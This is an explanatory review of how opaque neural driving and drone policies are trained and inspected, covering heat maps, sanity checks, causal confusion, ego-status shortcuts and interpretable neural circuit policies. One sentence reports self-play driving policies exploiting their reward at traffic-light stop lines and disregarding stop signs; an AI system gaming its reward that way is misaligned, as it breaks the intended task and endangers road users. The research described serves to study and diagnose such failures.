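# Opaque neural control policies and interpretable architectures in autonomous navigation

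## Why a neural driving or flying policy is hard to inspect

Autonomous navigation means getting a car, drone or robot to its destination without a person at the controls. The function that turns the vehicle's sensor readings into its next movement is called the policy. For a long time, engineers wrote policies mostly by hand, as rules and equations. Today a trained neural network often makes up part or all of the policy, and its behaviour depends on thousands to billions of numbers that no engineer chose. Anyone with access can print those numbers, but an accident investigator can't learn why a car braked by reading them.

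Researchers have tried either to explain what a network did after it was trained or to build the network so that its decisions must pass through parts a person can read. Judging either approach requires some understanding of what makes the network hard to read.

### How training produces a policy

In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues write a neural policy as π: O → A, a function from observations to actions. The observation might be a camera image plus the current speed. The action might be a steering angle, a set of motor commands or, in most recent driving research, a trajectory, which is a planned sequence of future positions that a separate controller follows.

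Imitation learning trains a network on recordings of an expert, usually a human driver. At each moment t, the recording holds an observation o_t and the expert's action a_t. Training adjusts the parameters θ of the network π_θ to minimize the total error, Σ loss(π_θ(o_t), a_t). This sum doesn't include the expert's reasons, so any computation that reproduces the expert's actions can minimize it.

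Reinforcement learning trains a policy without a record of the right answers. The policy acts, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward at each step. Training adjusts θ to raise the expected total reward. In *MonoRace*, Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) trained a racing drone this way, using a reward with a penalty for crashing and other terms for flying the course well. In April 2025, the drone beat three human world champions in a knockout race in Abu Dhabi. Its flying policy has only three hidden layers of 64 units, but more than 8,000 weights connect those layers. The policy turns an estimate of the drone's state into motor commands 500 times a second.

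In reinforcement learning, designers write down what they want as a reward, but they may still not know what the policy has learned. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) studies policies that learned to drive on a map of Tartu, Estonia, by practising against copies of themselves. It reports that the policies exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines and disregarded stop signs. Commercial developers often combine reinforcement learning with imitation. In *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) describe a first phase of imitation, which produces something like a competent human driver, and a second phase of reinforcement learning aimed at rare and dangerous situations.

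### Modular systems and end-to-end models

In a modular system, perception detects and classifies objects, prediction forecasts where they will go over the next several seconds, a planner chooses a path and speed, and control converts the planned trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. Each part passes a defined output to the next, such as a list of vehicles with positions and speeds.

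*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) illustrates the weakness of modular design with a misclassified traffic light. The error passes into the planned path and can cause a collision. But engineers can also look for the error in the output passed between modules. If the car drove through a red light and the perception output was "green", they have probably found the source.

An end-to-end model replaces the chain of modules with one trained network that turns sensor data into a trajectory or a control command. Tesla's Full Self-Driving V12, released in 2024, is the best-known commercial example. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, it replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single network. Training can shape every internal quantity to suit the driving task as a whole. However, as Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) point out in *Driving the Wrong Way*, developers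 lose the interfaces where they used to test one module at a time. Debugging becomes a cycle of collecting more data and retraining, "guided mainly by best guesses".

In their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) call the term "end-to-end" overloaded because many networks with that label still produce maps, object lists or occupancy grids on the way to a trajectory. They think the useful question is where to put the interfaces that must stay stable for safety and debugging. But an interface included in the design may have little effect in practice, because joint training can lead the planner to rely on the car's own speed or route signal and underuse the visual evidence.

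### The same steering behaviour, written twice

A small invented example shows what goes missing when a network takes over from a rule. Let offset be the car's distance in metres to the left of the lane centre, and heading the angle in degrees by which it points left of the road's direction. A hand-written rule for the steering angle, with left positive, could be:

steering = −4 × offset − 0.5 × heading

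For a car half a metre too far left and pointing 2 degrees left, the rule gives −2 − 1 = −3, so the car steers 3 degrees to the right. Anyone reading the rule can see that it corrects both errors by steering the car back toward the centre, and that one metre of offset counts as much as eight degrees of heading.

A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. With the weights below, a network of four ReLU units gives exactly the same steering angle as the rule for every input.

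| Unit | What it computes | Weight in the steering sum | Output for the car above | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | max(0, offset + 0.5 × heading) | −2.5 | 1.5 | −3.75 |
| B | max(0, −offset − 0.5 × heading) | +2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| C | max(0, offset − 0.5 × heading) | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| D | max(0, −offset + 0.5 × heading) | +1.5 | 0.5 | +0.75 |

The contributions add up to −3, as they should, but no unit represents offset or heading. Unit D steers a car even further left when it is already too far left. This looks like a fault when the unit is viewed alone, but it isn't one. Recovering the original rule requires doing the algebra across all four units.

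An activation pattern specifies which units are on and which are off, and within one pattern the network reduces to a single linear rule. The toy example was built so that every pattern gives the same rule. In a trained network, the rule generally changes from pattern to pattern, and n units allow up to 2^n patterns.

That figure is an upper bound, and people too often quote it without saying so. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, state that the number of patterns for one layer of m units with k inputs and weights in general position is the sum of the binomial coefficients C(m, i) for i from 0 to k. Eight units with two inputs therefore have 1 + 8 + 28 = 37 patterns, not 256. They also trained small deep networks on images of handwritten digits and counted the patterns in flat two-dimensional slices of the input space. The count stayed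 near half the square of the number of units, or about 1,800 for three layers of 20, and never grew exponentially.

It might be possible to list the patterns, at least in part, for a small network that receives a few measured quantities. This is much harder with camera images, because the formula gives the full 2^m patterns when a layer has no more units than inputs, and an image supplies hundreds of thousands of inputs. Most of those patterns would never occur on a real road, but nobody knows in advance which ones will, and each has a rule with a coefficient for every pixel.

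### Other sources of opacity

Size is only part of what makes a neural policy hard to inspect. Networks often represent more features than they have units, so each feature is spread over many units and each unit takes part in several unrelated features. Researchers call this superposition. Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo it by re-expressing a network's activity as a few active features from a large learned set. Wang, Xiao and colleagues, who study compact robot controllers, note that tangled responses can prevent interpretation even in networks with few neurons.

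Many policies carry an internal state between time steps, so each action depends on both the current image and what the network has kept from earlier ones. Two identical frames can therefore lead to different actions, and an investigator who has only the last frame before a crash is missing part of the input.

Feedback also makes these policies hard to inspect. A vehicle's action changes what its sensors pick up next, and a small error can lead it into situations that the training recordings hardly cover. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) gives an example in which two copies of one driving network start close to the road's edge. The copy trained by imitation steers too little and drifts off the road, while the copy trained by self-play slows down and recovers. Expert drivers rarely get that close to the edge, so their recordings rarely show how to recover. A correct explanation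 of the network's output for any single frame would not account for the drift. In *A Laboratory on the Road*, a study of European vehicle approval, Eriksson (2026) treats behaviour that emerges from interaction with an open physical environment as a separate form of opacity, in addition to the three that earlier work on algorithms had distinguished.

Correlated inputs may be the most deceptive source of difficulty, because a network can appear to perform very well while relying on the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a hypothetical network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking almost perfectly from the light, but on the road it will fail to brake for a pedestrian, because the light stays off until someone brakes. Such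 a cue, which predicts the right action in the data without being the reason for it, is called a shortcut.

The dashboard example is hypothetical, but the same paper cites a comparison of two imitation policies in a driving simulation in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One policy received an overhead image and the car's recent positions, and the other received only the image. Adding the position history improved the prediction of held-out expert actions (perplexity, where lower is better, fell from 0.989 to 0.834) but made the driving worse. The distance score dropped from 269 to 145, and collisions rose from 3.4 to 6.5, though the spread on the collision figures is wide. The comparison can't prove that a shortcut caused the worse driving, but it is consistent with what de Haan and colleagues deliberately produced in simpler tasks, where adding the previous action to the input worsened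 performance even though error on the recordings stayed close to zero.

### Explaining afterwards or building to be read

A post hoc explanation is an account of a network's decision, produced after training. A common example is a heat map, which marks the pixels that most influenced an output. A model is interpretable by design if it computes its decisions through parts a person can read, as the two-term steering rule does.

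An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, meaning that it sounds right but does not report what produced the decision. For the dashboard network, "It braked because a pedestrian was crossing" would match the output on every recording in which a pedestrian made the driver brake, and most people would accept it. It would still be false, because the network was responding to the dashboard light. Covering only the light would show that the explanation is false.

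Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case against relying on post hoc explanations at all in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Rudin argues that every such explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the original model perfectly would be the model, and nobody would need the original. If an explanation agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, users don't know which 10 per cent to distrust. Rudin also objects that heat maps show where the evidence is but not how the network uses it. In one of the paper's examples, the heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same on the same photograph of a dog.

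Rudin disputes the common defense of opaque models, that they perform better, and calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict re-arrest from more than 130 factors. A list of three if-then rules based on age, sex and prior offences did about as well on data from Broward County, Florida. Rudin expects similar results elsewhere because finite data usually admit many models of nearly equal accuracy, and a large enough set of them probably includes a simple one. Rudin therefore proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box where an interpretable model performs equally well.

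The usual reply is that perception from raw pixels is the hard case. Unlike age or prior offences, a pixel's brightness means nothing by itself, and the steering rule above is readable only because the offset and heading have already been measured. Rudin partly concedes this, limiting the strongest claim to structured data with meaningful features and granting that interpretability is much harder to define in vision. The paper's counterexample is a network that classifies birds in still photos, which is a very different task from controlling a car. The network compares parts of a photo with prototypical parts from training images, and is roughly as accurate as the network it was based on.

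Driving research offers a fairer test of how readable rules compare with learned policies when the input is already structured. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared planners on nuPlan, a simulator built from real traffic recordings that gives each planner a detailed map and the exact positions of other road users. A formula more than twenty years old, which sets acceleration from the car's speed, its target speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead, scored 76 to 77 out of 100 for driving. The best learned planner in the comparison scored 72 to 73. Learned planners have improved since, but the result is hard to reconcile with the assumption that readable rules must drive worse. The comparison did not test driving from camera pixels, because nuPlan handled perception.

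### Three questions for every design

The argument between Rudin and the builders of camera-driven vehicles won't be settled in general terms. It depends on what a particular readable part does in a particular vehicle, which comes down to three questions:

1. Does the action depend on the readable part? The test is an intervention: change that part, hold everything else fixed, and check whether the action changes.
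2. Does the part mean what its label says? A unit labelled "pedestrian" could respond to zebra crossings and still drive the brakes.
3. What did readability cost in driving or flying performance, compared with a similar network that lacks it?

A design can do well on one of these and badly on another. The car that relies on the dashboard light is dangerous, even though the light passes the test of dependence and everyone knows what it means.

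### Why open-loop scores are a poor measure of the cost

Most published findings on whether interpretable architectures reduce driving performance rely on open-loop testing. The tester runs the policy on recorded scenes and compares its output with what the human driver did, so the policy's actions never affect the next frame. In closed-loop testing, the policy drives in a simulator or on a road, and its actions affect what it encounters next.

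The standard open-loop measure is average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between the planned positions and the recorded ones. A plan that runs smoothly 0.4 metres to the left of the human path has an ADE of 0.4 metres. A plan that alternates between 0.4 metres left and 0.4 metres right from one point to the next has the same ADE, even though it is not drivable.

A plan's distance from the path a human drove can be a poor guide to how well a model drives. Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, examined one driving model's plans in a closed-loop simulator. Plans from runs that ended in a collision lay closer to the human path (a median of 1.2 metres) than plans from completed runs (2.0 metres). When they smoothed the middle of each plan, its average distance from the human path changed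 by about 3 centimetres, but the driving score rose from 23.1 to 39.6.

The nuPlan comparison showed the same reversal between planners. A simple learned planner scored 86 in open-loop testing but only 50 to 54 in closed-loop testing, where it had to drive. The old acceleration formula scored 38 in open-loop testing and twice that when driving. Guan and colleagues attribute such disagreements partly to open-loop tests, which score the policy only in situations the expert reached, penalize safe alternatives to the expert's choice, and usually ignore how other road users react and whether the policy breaks traffic rules. They also note that closed-loop results depend on the controller and the simulator.

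In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results and found a rank correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and closed-loop driving score across seven methods. The negative sign is expected, but with so few methods the correlation is indistinguishable from zero. An open-loop score that checks for collisions, staying on the road and making progress had a much stronger correlation with driving score, 0.90 across eight methods. However, the method with the best safety marks ranked third on this open-loop score and fifth in closed-loop driving, because it drove too slowly.

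Open-loop measures such as ADE may still reveal a very bad policy. *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark with more varied traffic, found that the model with the largest displacement error was also the worst driver, although the model with the smallest error was not the best. But the loss in driving score from making a decent network readable is usually only a few points, so an unchanged ADE is weak evidence that the readable version drives as well. A fair comparison runs both versions closed-loop in the same simulator with the same controller.

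## What heat maps showed about camera-to-steering networks, and what they missed

A heat map lets anyone check whether a steering network responds to the lane markings or to the sky. In 2016, engineers at the chip maker NVIDIA built a heat-map tool for a network that steered a real car. They also ran an experiment to check the maps, which many later users of heat maps did not do.

### PilotNet

*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) described the network that NVIDIA later named PilotNet. It takes the image from one front-facing camera and outputs a single number, 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. The output is zero for driving straight, where the radius is infinite, and negative for left turns. PilotNet doesn't control speed or braking.

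The first of the network's nine layers rescales the pixel values. The next five are convolutional. Each slides small filters across its input and records how strongly each filter responds at each position, producing grids of responses called feature maps. Three fully connected layers then turn the last feature maps into the steering command. The network has some 27 million connections but only about 250,000 parameters, because each filter uses the same weights at every position.

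NVIDIA trained PilotNet by imitation on about 72 hours of human driving, mostly in New Jersey, using only frames in which the driver was keeping to a lane. Human drivers rarely stray far from the centre, so the team added images from cameras mounted to the left and right, along with artificially shifted and rotated views. They paired each added image with a steering command that would return the car to position within two seconds.

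To estimate how well the network drove, the team replayed recorded video in a simulator that warped each frame to match the network's steering. Whenever the simulated car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator counted a human intervention and reset the car. The team assumed that a real intervention would take six seconds:

autonomy = (1 − interventions × 6 seconds / elapsed seconds) × 100

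Each intervention counts as six seconds of human driving, so ten interventions in 600 seconds give an autonomy score of 90 per cent. On a typical drive from NVIDIA's office in Holmdel to Atlantic Highlands, the car steered itself about 98 per cent of the time, excluding lane changes and turns onto other roads. It also covered ten miles of the Garden State Parkway without an intervention. A score of 98 per cent still allows twelve interventions an hour, which is far from driverless, but the network had learned to steer without anyone labelling lane markings for it. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), a retrospective, lists among the project's original questions whether steering commands paired with video contain enough information to learn to steer. They largely did, but the drives did not show what the network had learned to detect.

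### How VisualBackProp draws a heat map

The tool is described in Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016), in *VisualBackProp*. It relies on a difference between layers. Deep feature maps have shed most of the irrelevant detail but are coarse, while shallow ones are sharp but cluttered. VisualBackProp combines them as follows:

1. Run the network on an image and average the feature maps within each convolutional layer, which leaves one map per layer.
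2. Enlarge the deepest averaged map to the size of the map one layer closer to the image.
3. Multiply the two maps position by position.
4. Enlarge the product to the size of the next map and multiply again, continuing until the result is the size of the input image.
5. Rescale the values to run from 0 to 1 and lay the result over the image.

Suppose a deep map has two cells with values 0 and 3, and a shallower map has four cells with values 5, 1, 0 and 2. Enlarging the deep map to four cells gives 0, 0, 3, 3. Multiplying the two maps cell by cell gives 0, 0, 0, 6, which rescales to 0, 0, 0, 1. The strongest shallow response, the 5, is lost because the deeper layer had no activity there.

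VisualBackProp computed a map in 2.0 milliseconds on a laptop graphics chip, fast enough to run live in the car. Layer-wise relevance propagation, an established method that produced similar pictures, took 24.6 milliseconds. The maps also helped with debugging. On one sharp turn, a test network's prediction was wrong by about 21 degrees of steering-wheel angle, and the map showed that the network had picked up a poor cue. Researchers later applied heat maps to a 19-neuron steering controller.

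*Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) presents reassuring heat maps for PilotNet. They highlight lane lines, the lower edges of cars and the grass beside an unmarked road, but not a crosswalk line running across the road. One map highlights a partly hidden construction vehicle of a kind that, as far as the team knew, the training data didn't contain.

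VisualBackProp has two gaps. It multiplies activations but ignores the weights between them, which determine whether a response pushes the output up or down. Bojarski and colleagues derive a formula for each pixel's contribution that includes the weights, and argue that omitting them matters little when filters are small. The second gap is harder to justify. The calculation starts at the last convolutional layer, so it omits the fully connected layers, a limitation that *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021) also points out. Replacing the weights in PilotNet's last three layers with random numbers would ruin its steering but leave the heat map unchanged.

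### Moving the highlighted pixels

The 2017 experiment tested whether the highlighted regions controlled the steering. Bojarski and colleagues divided each image's pixels into two groups. One contained everything above a brightness threshold in the heat map, plus a 30-pixel margin, and the other contained the rest. They shifted one group sideways, left the other in place, and gave the altered image to PilotNet.

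Across 200 images, shifting the highlighted regions changed the median steering output in proportion to the shift, and by nearly as much as shifting the whole image did. Shifting only the background had a much smaller effect. This intervention supports the claim that PilotNet steered mainly by the regions the maps marked.

It is less clear how much this result shows about the maps themselves. Because of the margin, the shifted pixels included many that the map had not highlighted. The test also did not compare the map with any other mask. A hand-drawn outline of the road might have done just as well, since shifting the pixels inside almost any mask that contains the road edges should change the steering. The median over 200 images could also hide a minority in which the network relied on something strange, and those are the images a safety engineer most wants to find.

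### Where, but not what or why

Even an accurate heat map is open to Rudin's objection that it shows where the evidence is but not how the network uses it. In one PilotNet image of a road without lane markings, the map highlights the parked cars along the road. The 2017 paper explains that the cars indicate the edge of the road. That is a sensible guess, but the map supports it no better than the alternative that the network treats parked cars as obstacles to avoid. Both would produce the same steering on that street. They could produce different steering if a delivery van were parked in the middle of the lane, but the heat map would be bright over the van in either case.

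Motzkus and Bernhard make the same objection to heat maps of current driving models and add that the maps tend to show only the most prominent of several factors behind a decision. They looked for features inside the network instead.

### Heat maps of randomized networks

A more basic worry is that some maps may depend very little on the network they are meant to explain. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random values, from the output layer back to the input, and checking whether the maps changed. They also trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it could only memorize its training images, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A method that explains what a network has learned should produce clearly different maps in both tests.

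| Method | How it scores the image | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How much a tiny change in each pixel would change the output | Passes |
| GradCAM | The same idea, applied to the last convolutional feature maps | Passes |
| Gradient × input | The gradient multiplied by the pixel's value | Mixed |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients summed as the image goes from a blank baseline to full strength | Mixed |
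| Guided backpropagation | The gradient, with negative values set to zero on the way back | Fails |
| Guided GradCAM | Guided backpropagation multiplied by GradCAM | Fails |

When Adebayo and colleagues randomized the top layers of an image classifier, the signs of the values in its integrated-gradients maps became unrelated to the original ones almost at once. Yet a viewer could still make out the photographed bird in the maps after they had randomized many layers, because its shape came from the input image. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no trained network, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the heat maps.

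*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that these verdicts depend on the task. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation passed too. Passing shows only that a map responds to the network's weights, not that it is faithful. Both studies used image classifiers rather than driving networks, and Adebayo and colleagues did not describe VisualBackProp. Its maps do not depend on the fully connected layers, however, which is the same kind of failure and follows from the arithmetic without any experiment.

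### Causal confusion

A faithful heat map could still expose some shortcuts. For the hypothetical network that brakes when the dashboard light comes on, the map would be bright over the light, and an attentive engineer would see the problem. De Haan and colleagues studied why imitation learning produces such policies and whether a training procedure could remove the shortcut without anyone having to notice it.

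Their causal graph has three parts. The observation at time t consists of separate factors X₁ to Xₙ, such as the pedestrian's position and the state of the dashboard light. A is the expert's action. Z is the observation and action from the previous moment, and it has arrows to A and to every factor. Only some factors, such as the pedestrian's position, have an arrow to A. The light has none, but it still predicts braking because a driver who was braking a moment ago turned it on and is usually still braking now.

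Once the policy drives, its own past actions replace the expert's in Z, and the correlation may no longer hold. The arrows from the factors to A show what would happen if someone set a factor by hand. Putting a pedestrian in the road would make a human driver brake, but switching the light on would not.

The team reproduced the problem in simpler tasks: a car that must get up a hill (MountainCar), a hopping robot and three Atari games. In the Atari games, the previous action appeared as a small number on the screen. The Pong policy that saw this number predicted held-out expert actions better than the ordinary policy did, but it played worse.

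Measurements from MountainCar show why more recordings of the same kind may not help. The two factors that caused the expert's actions carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about them. The previous action carried 0.654 bits, more than one of the true causes. Standard causal-discovery methods try to correct for this by measuring how much information each factor adds once Z is known. Here the values were 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027 bits, which would suggest that nothing caused the expert to act. The method fails because Z almost completely determines what comes next.

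De Haan and colleagues therefore used interventions. They first trained a single network to act under every possible guess about which factors matter. Each guess is a mask G with a 1 for each factor the policy may use and a 0 for each it may not. The policy, f(X ⊙ G, G), receives only the permitted factors and the mask. MountainCar has three factors, so it has eight masks.

They then ran the policy under different masks and recorded the total reward for each episode. With 30 factors there are more than a billion masks, too many to try, so they assumed that each factor adds or subtracts a fixed amount of reward, estimated those amounts by linear regression, and kept the factors that helped. In a second version, they asked the expert what to do in the situations where the masked policies' actions differed most.

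In MountainCar and the hopping task, running the policies identified the correct causes within tens of episodes. A rival method, which matches the expert's whole trajectories instead of single actions, needed about 1,500 episodes to perform as well on the hopping task. In Pong and one other Atari game, the procedure produced a policy that performed as well as one never given the extra number.

There are serious obstacles to using this method on a camera-driven car, and the team openly acknowledges several of them. The method needs inputs that are already separated into meaningful factors. When the team mixed MountainCar's three inputs by a fixed rotation, the reward after 20 expert queries fell from −140 to −165. For the Atari games, they had to train another network to compress each frame into 30 or 50 numbers, which reduced performance somewhat, and expert queries didn't work there at all.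 Finding out whether a policy relies on the wrong cue requires running it, which is harmless in Pong but would have to be done in a simulator for a real car. The team tested the remedy only on synthetic tasks.

Later remedies relax some of these demands. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary only the state in which a demonstration starts, and need neither rewards nor further expert queries. They prove that their method never discards a true cause under certain assumptions, but they too assume separated factors, and they tested it on two simple control systems. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where people look to guide the network's attention during training, which supplies some of the information about reasons that the recorded actions lack.

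### The past-motion shortcut

Driving researchers later found a cue comparable to the dashboard light in their main benchmark. Many end-to-end models receive the car's own speed, acceleration and rate of turning, known as ego status, along with the camera images. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a small network, Ego-MLP, on ego status and a driving command such as "turn left", with no camera input. They compared it with two prominent camera-based models, UniAD and VAD, on nuScenes, a set of recorded drives used for open-loop testing.

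| Model | Cameras | Ego status | Displacement error (m) | Collisions (%) | Road-edge crossings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue straight at current speed | No | Yes | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |
| Ego-MLP | No | Yes | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |
| UniAD | Yes | No | 1.03 | 0.77 | 1.93 |
| UniAD | Yes | Yes | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
| VAD | Yes | No | 1.25 | 1.09 | 3.82 |
| VAD | Yes | Yes | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |

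On displacement error, the network without cameras matched or beat all the others, partly because the car drives straight in 73.9 per cent of nuScenes, where continuing as before is usually right. Li and colleagues added the measure in the last column, which shows a problem the usual scores did not capture. Ego-MLP's plans crossed the road edge nearly twice as often as those of UniAD with ego status.

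Ego-MLP's score is mainly evidence against the benchmark, because a camera model with a similar score could still be using its cameras. Li and colleagues therefore tested VAD directly by changing its inputs. When they gave it blank images, its object detection collapsed but its planned trajectories changed little. When they set the speed input to 100 metres per second, the trajectories became wildly impractical.

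Unlike the dashboard light, speed helps determine where the car will be in three seconds, so a good planner has to take it into account. It becomes a shortcut when the network uses it instead of the evidence that should change the car's motion, such as a red light ahead.

A heat map would be a poor way to discover that a planner relies on ego status, because ego status reaches the planner as a few numbers and has no pixels to highlight. VisualBackProp also rescales every map so that its brightest point has the value 1. A planner whose output barely depends on the images could therefore have heat maps as vivid as those of a planner that relies on them.

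*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) disputes the broader conclusion that open-loop tests are worthless. It argues that the problem is the choice of test scenes and measures, and that open-loop testing is valuable because it is fast. This reasonably supports better open-loop tests, but not using the nuScenes displacement error on its own.

Reliance on ego status remains a concern in newer planners. In November 2026, *MOVER* (Li, Jiang and colleagues) still reported nuScenes results both with and without direct ego status, with errors of 0.50 and 0.55 metres respectively. The gap is much smaller than UniAD's, which might mean that newer planners use their cameras better, but the version without direct ego status still receives motion data indirectly through the scene features. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) tested models that produce text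 as well as trajectories and found that the trajectories depended mainly on the images and the car's motion history. According to *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026), it remains unclear whether models with a language component drive better because of causal reasoning or because of shortcuts that the language makes possible.

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, designed a planner to limit the shortcut. Past motion and the intended route enter at only one point, and the planner has to combine them with the image from there. The team then recombined 9,000 images with three routes and two motion histories, and measured how much each input contributed to the variation in the planner's internal features. The image alone accounted for 14.3 per cent, motion history for 24.0 and route for 26.1. Combinations of the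 image with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5 per cent. The planner therefore uses its camera, but the exact shares depend on the two motion histories the team chose, and they describe internal features, not the final trajectories.

### Training a network to have better heat maps

Everything so far draws heat maps for a network that someone else trained to drive. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, changed the training itself so that the feature maps would be sparse and localized. They started from TCP, an imitation-trained model that drives in the CARLA simulator with one camera, and added a diversity loss to its training objective:

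L = λ_div × L_div + λ_baseline × L_baseline

L_div = − Σ over positions of max(ŝ¹, ŝ², …, ŝⁿ)

The baseline loss trains the network to imitate the expert. A separate loss is calculated from the feature maps. For each map l, the value ŝˡ at a position is that position's share of the map's total activity, scaled down if the whole map is weak. The loss takes the largest ŝˡ at each position, adds these maxima up, and makes the sum negative. For two equally strong maps with four positions each, the loss is −1 if both put all their activity in the same position. It is also −1 if both spread their activity evenly, because the four maxima are each a quarter. If each map concentrates on a different position, the loss is −2. Training therefore favours maps that are focused and don't overlap.

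Mirzaie and Rosenhahn tested the result on a public set of CARLA routes and on the secret routes of the CARLA leaderboard. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with a penalty for infractions.

| Measure | TCP, public routes | With diversity loss | TCP, leaderboard | With diversity loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 53.10 | 61.87 | 58.56 | 70.74 |
| Route completion (%) | 88.39 | 98.35 | 83.14 | 95.60 |
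| Red lights run per km | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Collisions with fixed objects per km | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Collisions with vehicles per km | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Stop signs run per km | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Most of these closed-loop results improved. The same loss raised the score of a second model, TransFuser, from 19.71 to 29.60. If the gains hold up, making the models more readable did not worsen their driving here.

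The size of the gain is uncertain because TCP's leaderboard scores vary widely. One group's reproduction scored 48, Mirzaie and Rosenhahn's scored 58.56, and TCP's developers originally reported 69, close to the improved model's 70.74. The result is also sensitive to the weight λ_div. On the public routes, four of the six weights tried gave a lower driving score than the 53.10 of the model without the loss, and the worst gave 42.87.

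The evidence that the network became more interpretable is weaker than the driving scores. The heat map's coverage of each pedestrian, cyclist, vehicle and traffic light rose from 6–9 per cent to 27–33 per cent, depending on the town. But the share of the highlighted area that fell on those objects stayed at 1 or 2 per cent. Unless rounding hides a change, the simplest explanation is that the highlighted area grew and so covered more of everything. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn suggest instead that the model also uses helpful features outside the labelled objects.

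They also report the correlation between the amount of highlighting and steering, which is +0.12 and +0.19 for the new model's two outputs and −0.22 and −0.06 for the original's. They take the positive signs as evidence of attention to relevant cues. But highlighting accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation in the new model's steering (the square of the correlation), and for one of the two outputs the original model's correlation was stronger, though negative.

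Mirzaie and Rosenhahn are right to say that better interpretability "correlates" with fewer infractions. Because adding the loss was an intervention on training, the comparison is some evidence that the loss improved the driving. It isn't evidence that the clearer heat maps did, because a penalty on redundant features could help a network generalize whether or not anyone can interpret the result. The paper reports only driving scores for the comparison across all six loss weights, so it doesn't show whether map clarity and infractions changed together. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn also didn't move or mask the highlighted pixels to test whether the steering changed in response, though NVIDIA had done this with PilotNet eight years earlier.

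## The 19-neuron steering controller and its successors

VisualBackProp's heat maps don't show how a network turns image features into a steering command. Researchers at TU Wien, IST Austria and MIT tried to make that part of the network small enough for a person to inspect every neuron. *Neural Circuit Policies Enabling Auditable Autonomy* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) describes a controller that uses 19 neurons and 253 connections to turn 32 image features into steering. They call such a controller a neural circuit policy (NCP). Hasani's doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments* (2020), describes an earlier version of the work in more detail.

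### The liquid time-constant neuron

An NCP is recurrent, meaning that each neuron holds a value that carries over from one camera frame to the next. The value follows an equation that neuroscientists use for the voltage of a biological neuron:

C_i × dx_i/dt = g_i × (L_i − x_i) + Σ_j w_ij × s_ij × (E_ij − x_i)

s_ij = σ(γ_ij × (x_j − μ_ij))

- x_i is the current value of neuron i, and dx_i/dt is how fast it is changing.
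- C_i, the capacitance, slows every change. A neuron with a large C_i responds sluggishly.
- g_i × (L_i − x_i) is the leak. It pulls the neuron back to its resting value L_i with strength g_i.
- w_ij is the greatest strength of the synapse (the connection) from neuron j to neuron i.
- s_ij, between 0 and 1, is how far that synapse is open. The S-shaped function σ makes it half open when x_j equals μ_ij, and γ_ij sets how abruptly it opens.
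- E_ij is the value toward which the open synapse pulls neuron i. A high E_ij excites the neuron and a low one inhibits it.

Because x_i appears in every pull on the right-hand side, an open synapse changes both where the neuron settles and how quickly it gets there. The time constant, which measures how long the neuron takes to settle, is

τ_i = C_i / (g_i + Σ_j w_ij × s_ij)

Suppose C and g are both 1, the resting value is 0, and the neuron has one synapse with w = 3 and E = 1. With the synapse closed, the neuron settles at 0 with a time constant of 1. With the synapse fully open, it settles at 3/4 with a time constant of 1/4, so it reacts four times as fast. The team calls these neurons liquid time-constant (LTC) neurons because τ varies with the input. In the older continuous-time recurrent network (CT-RNN), τ is fixed.

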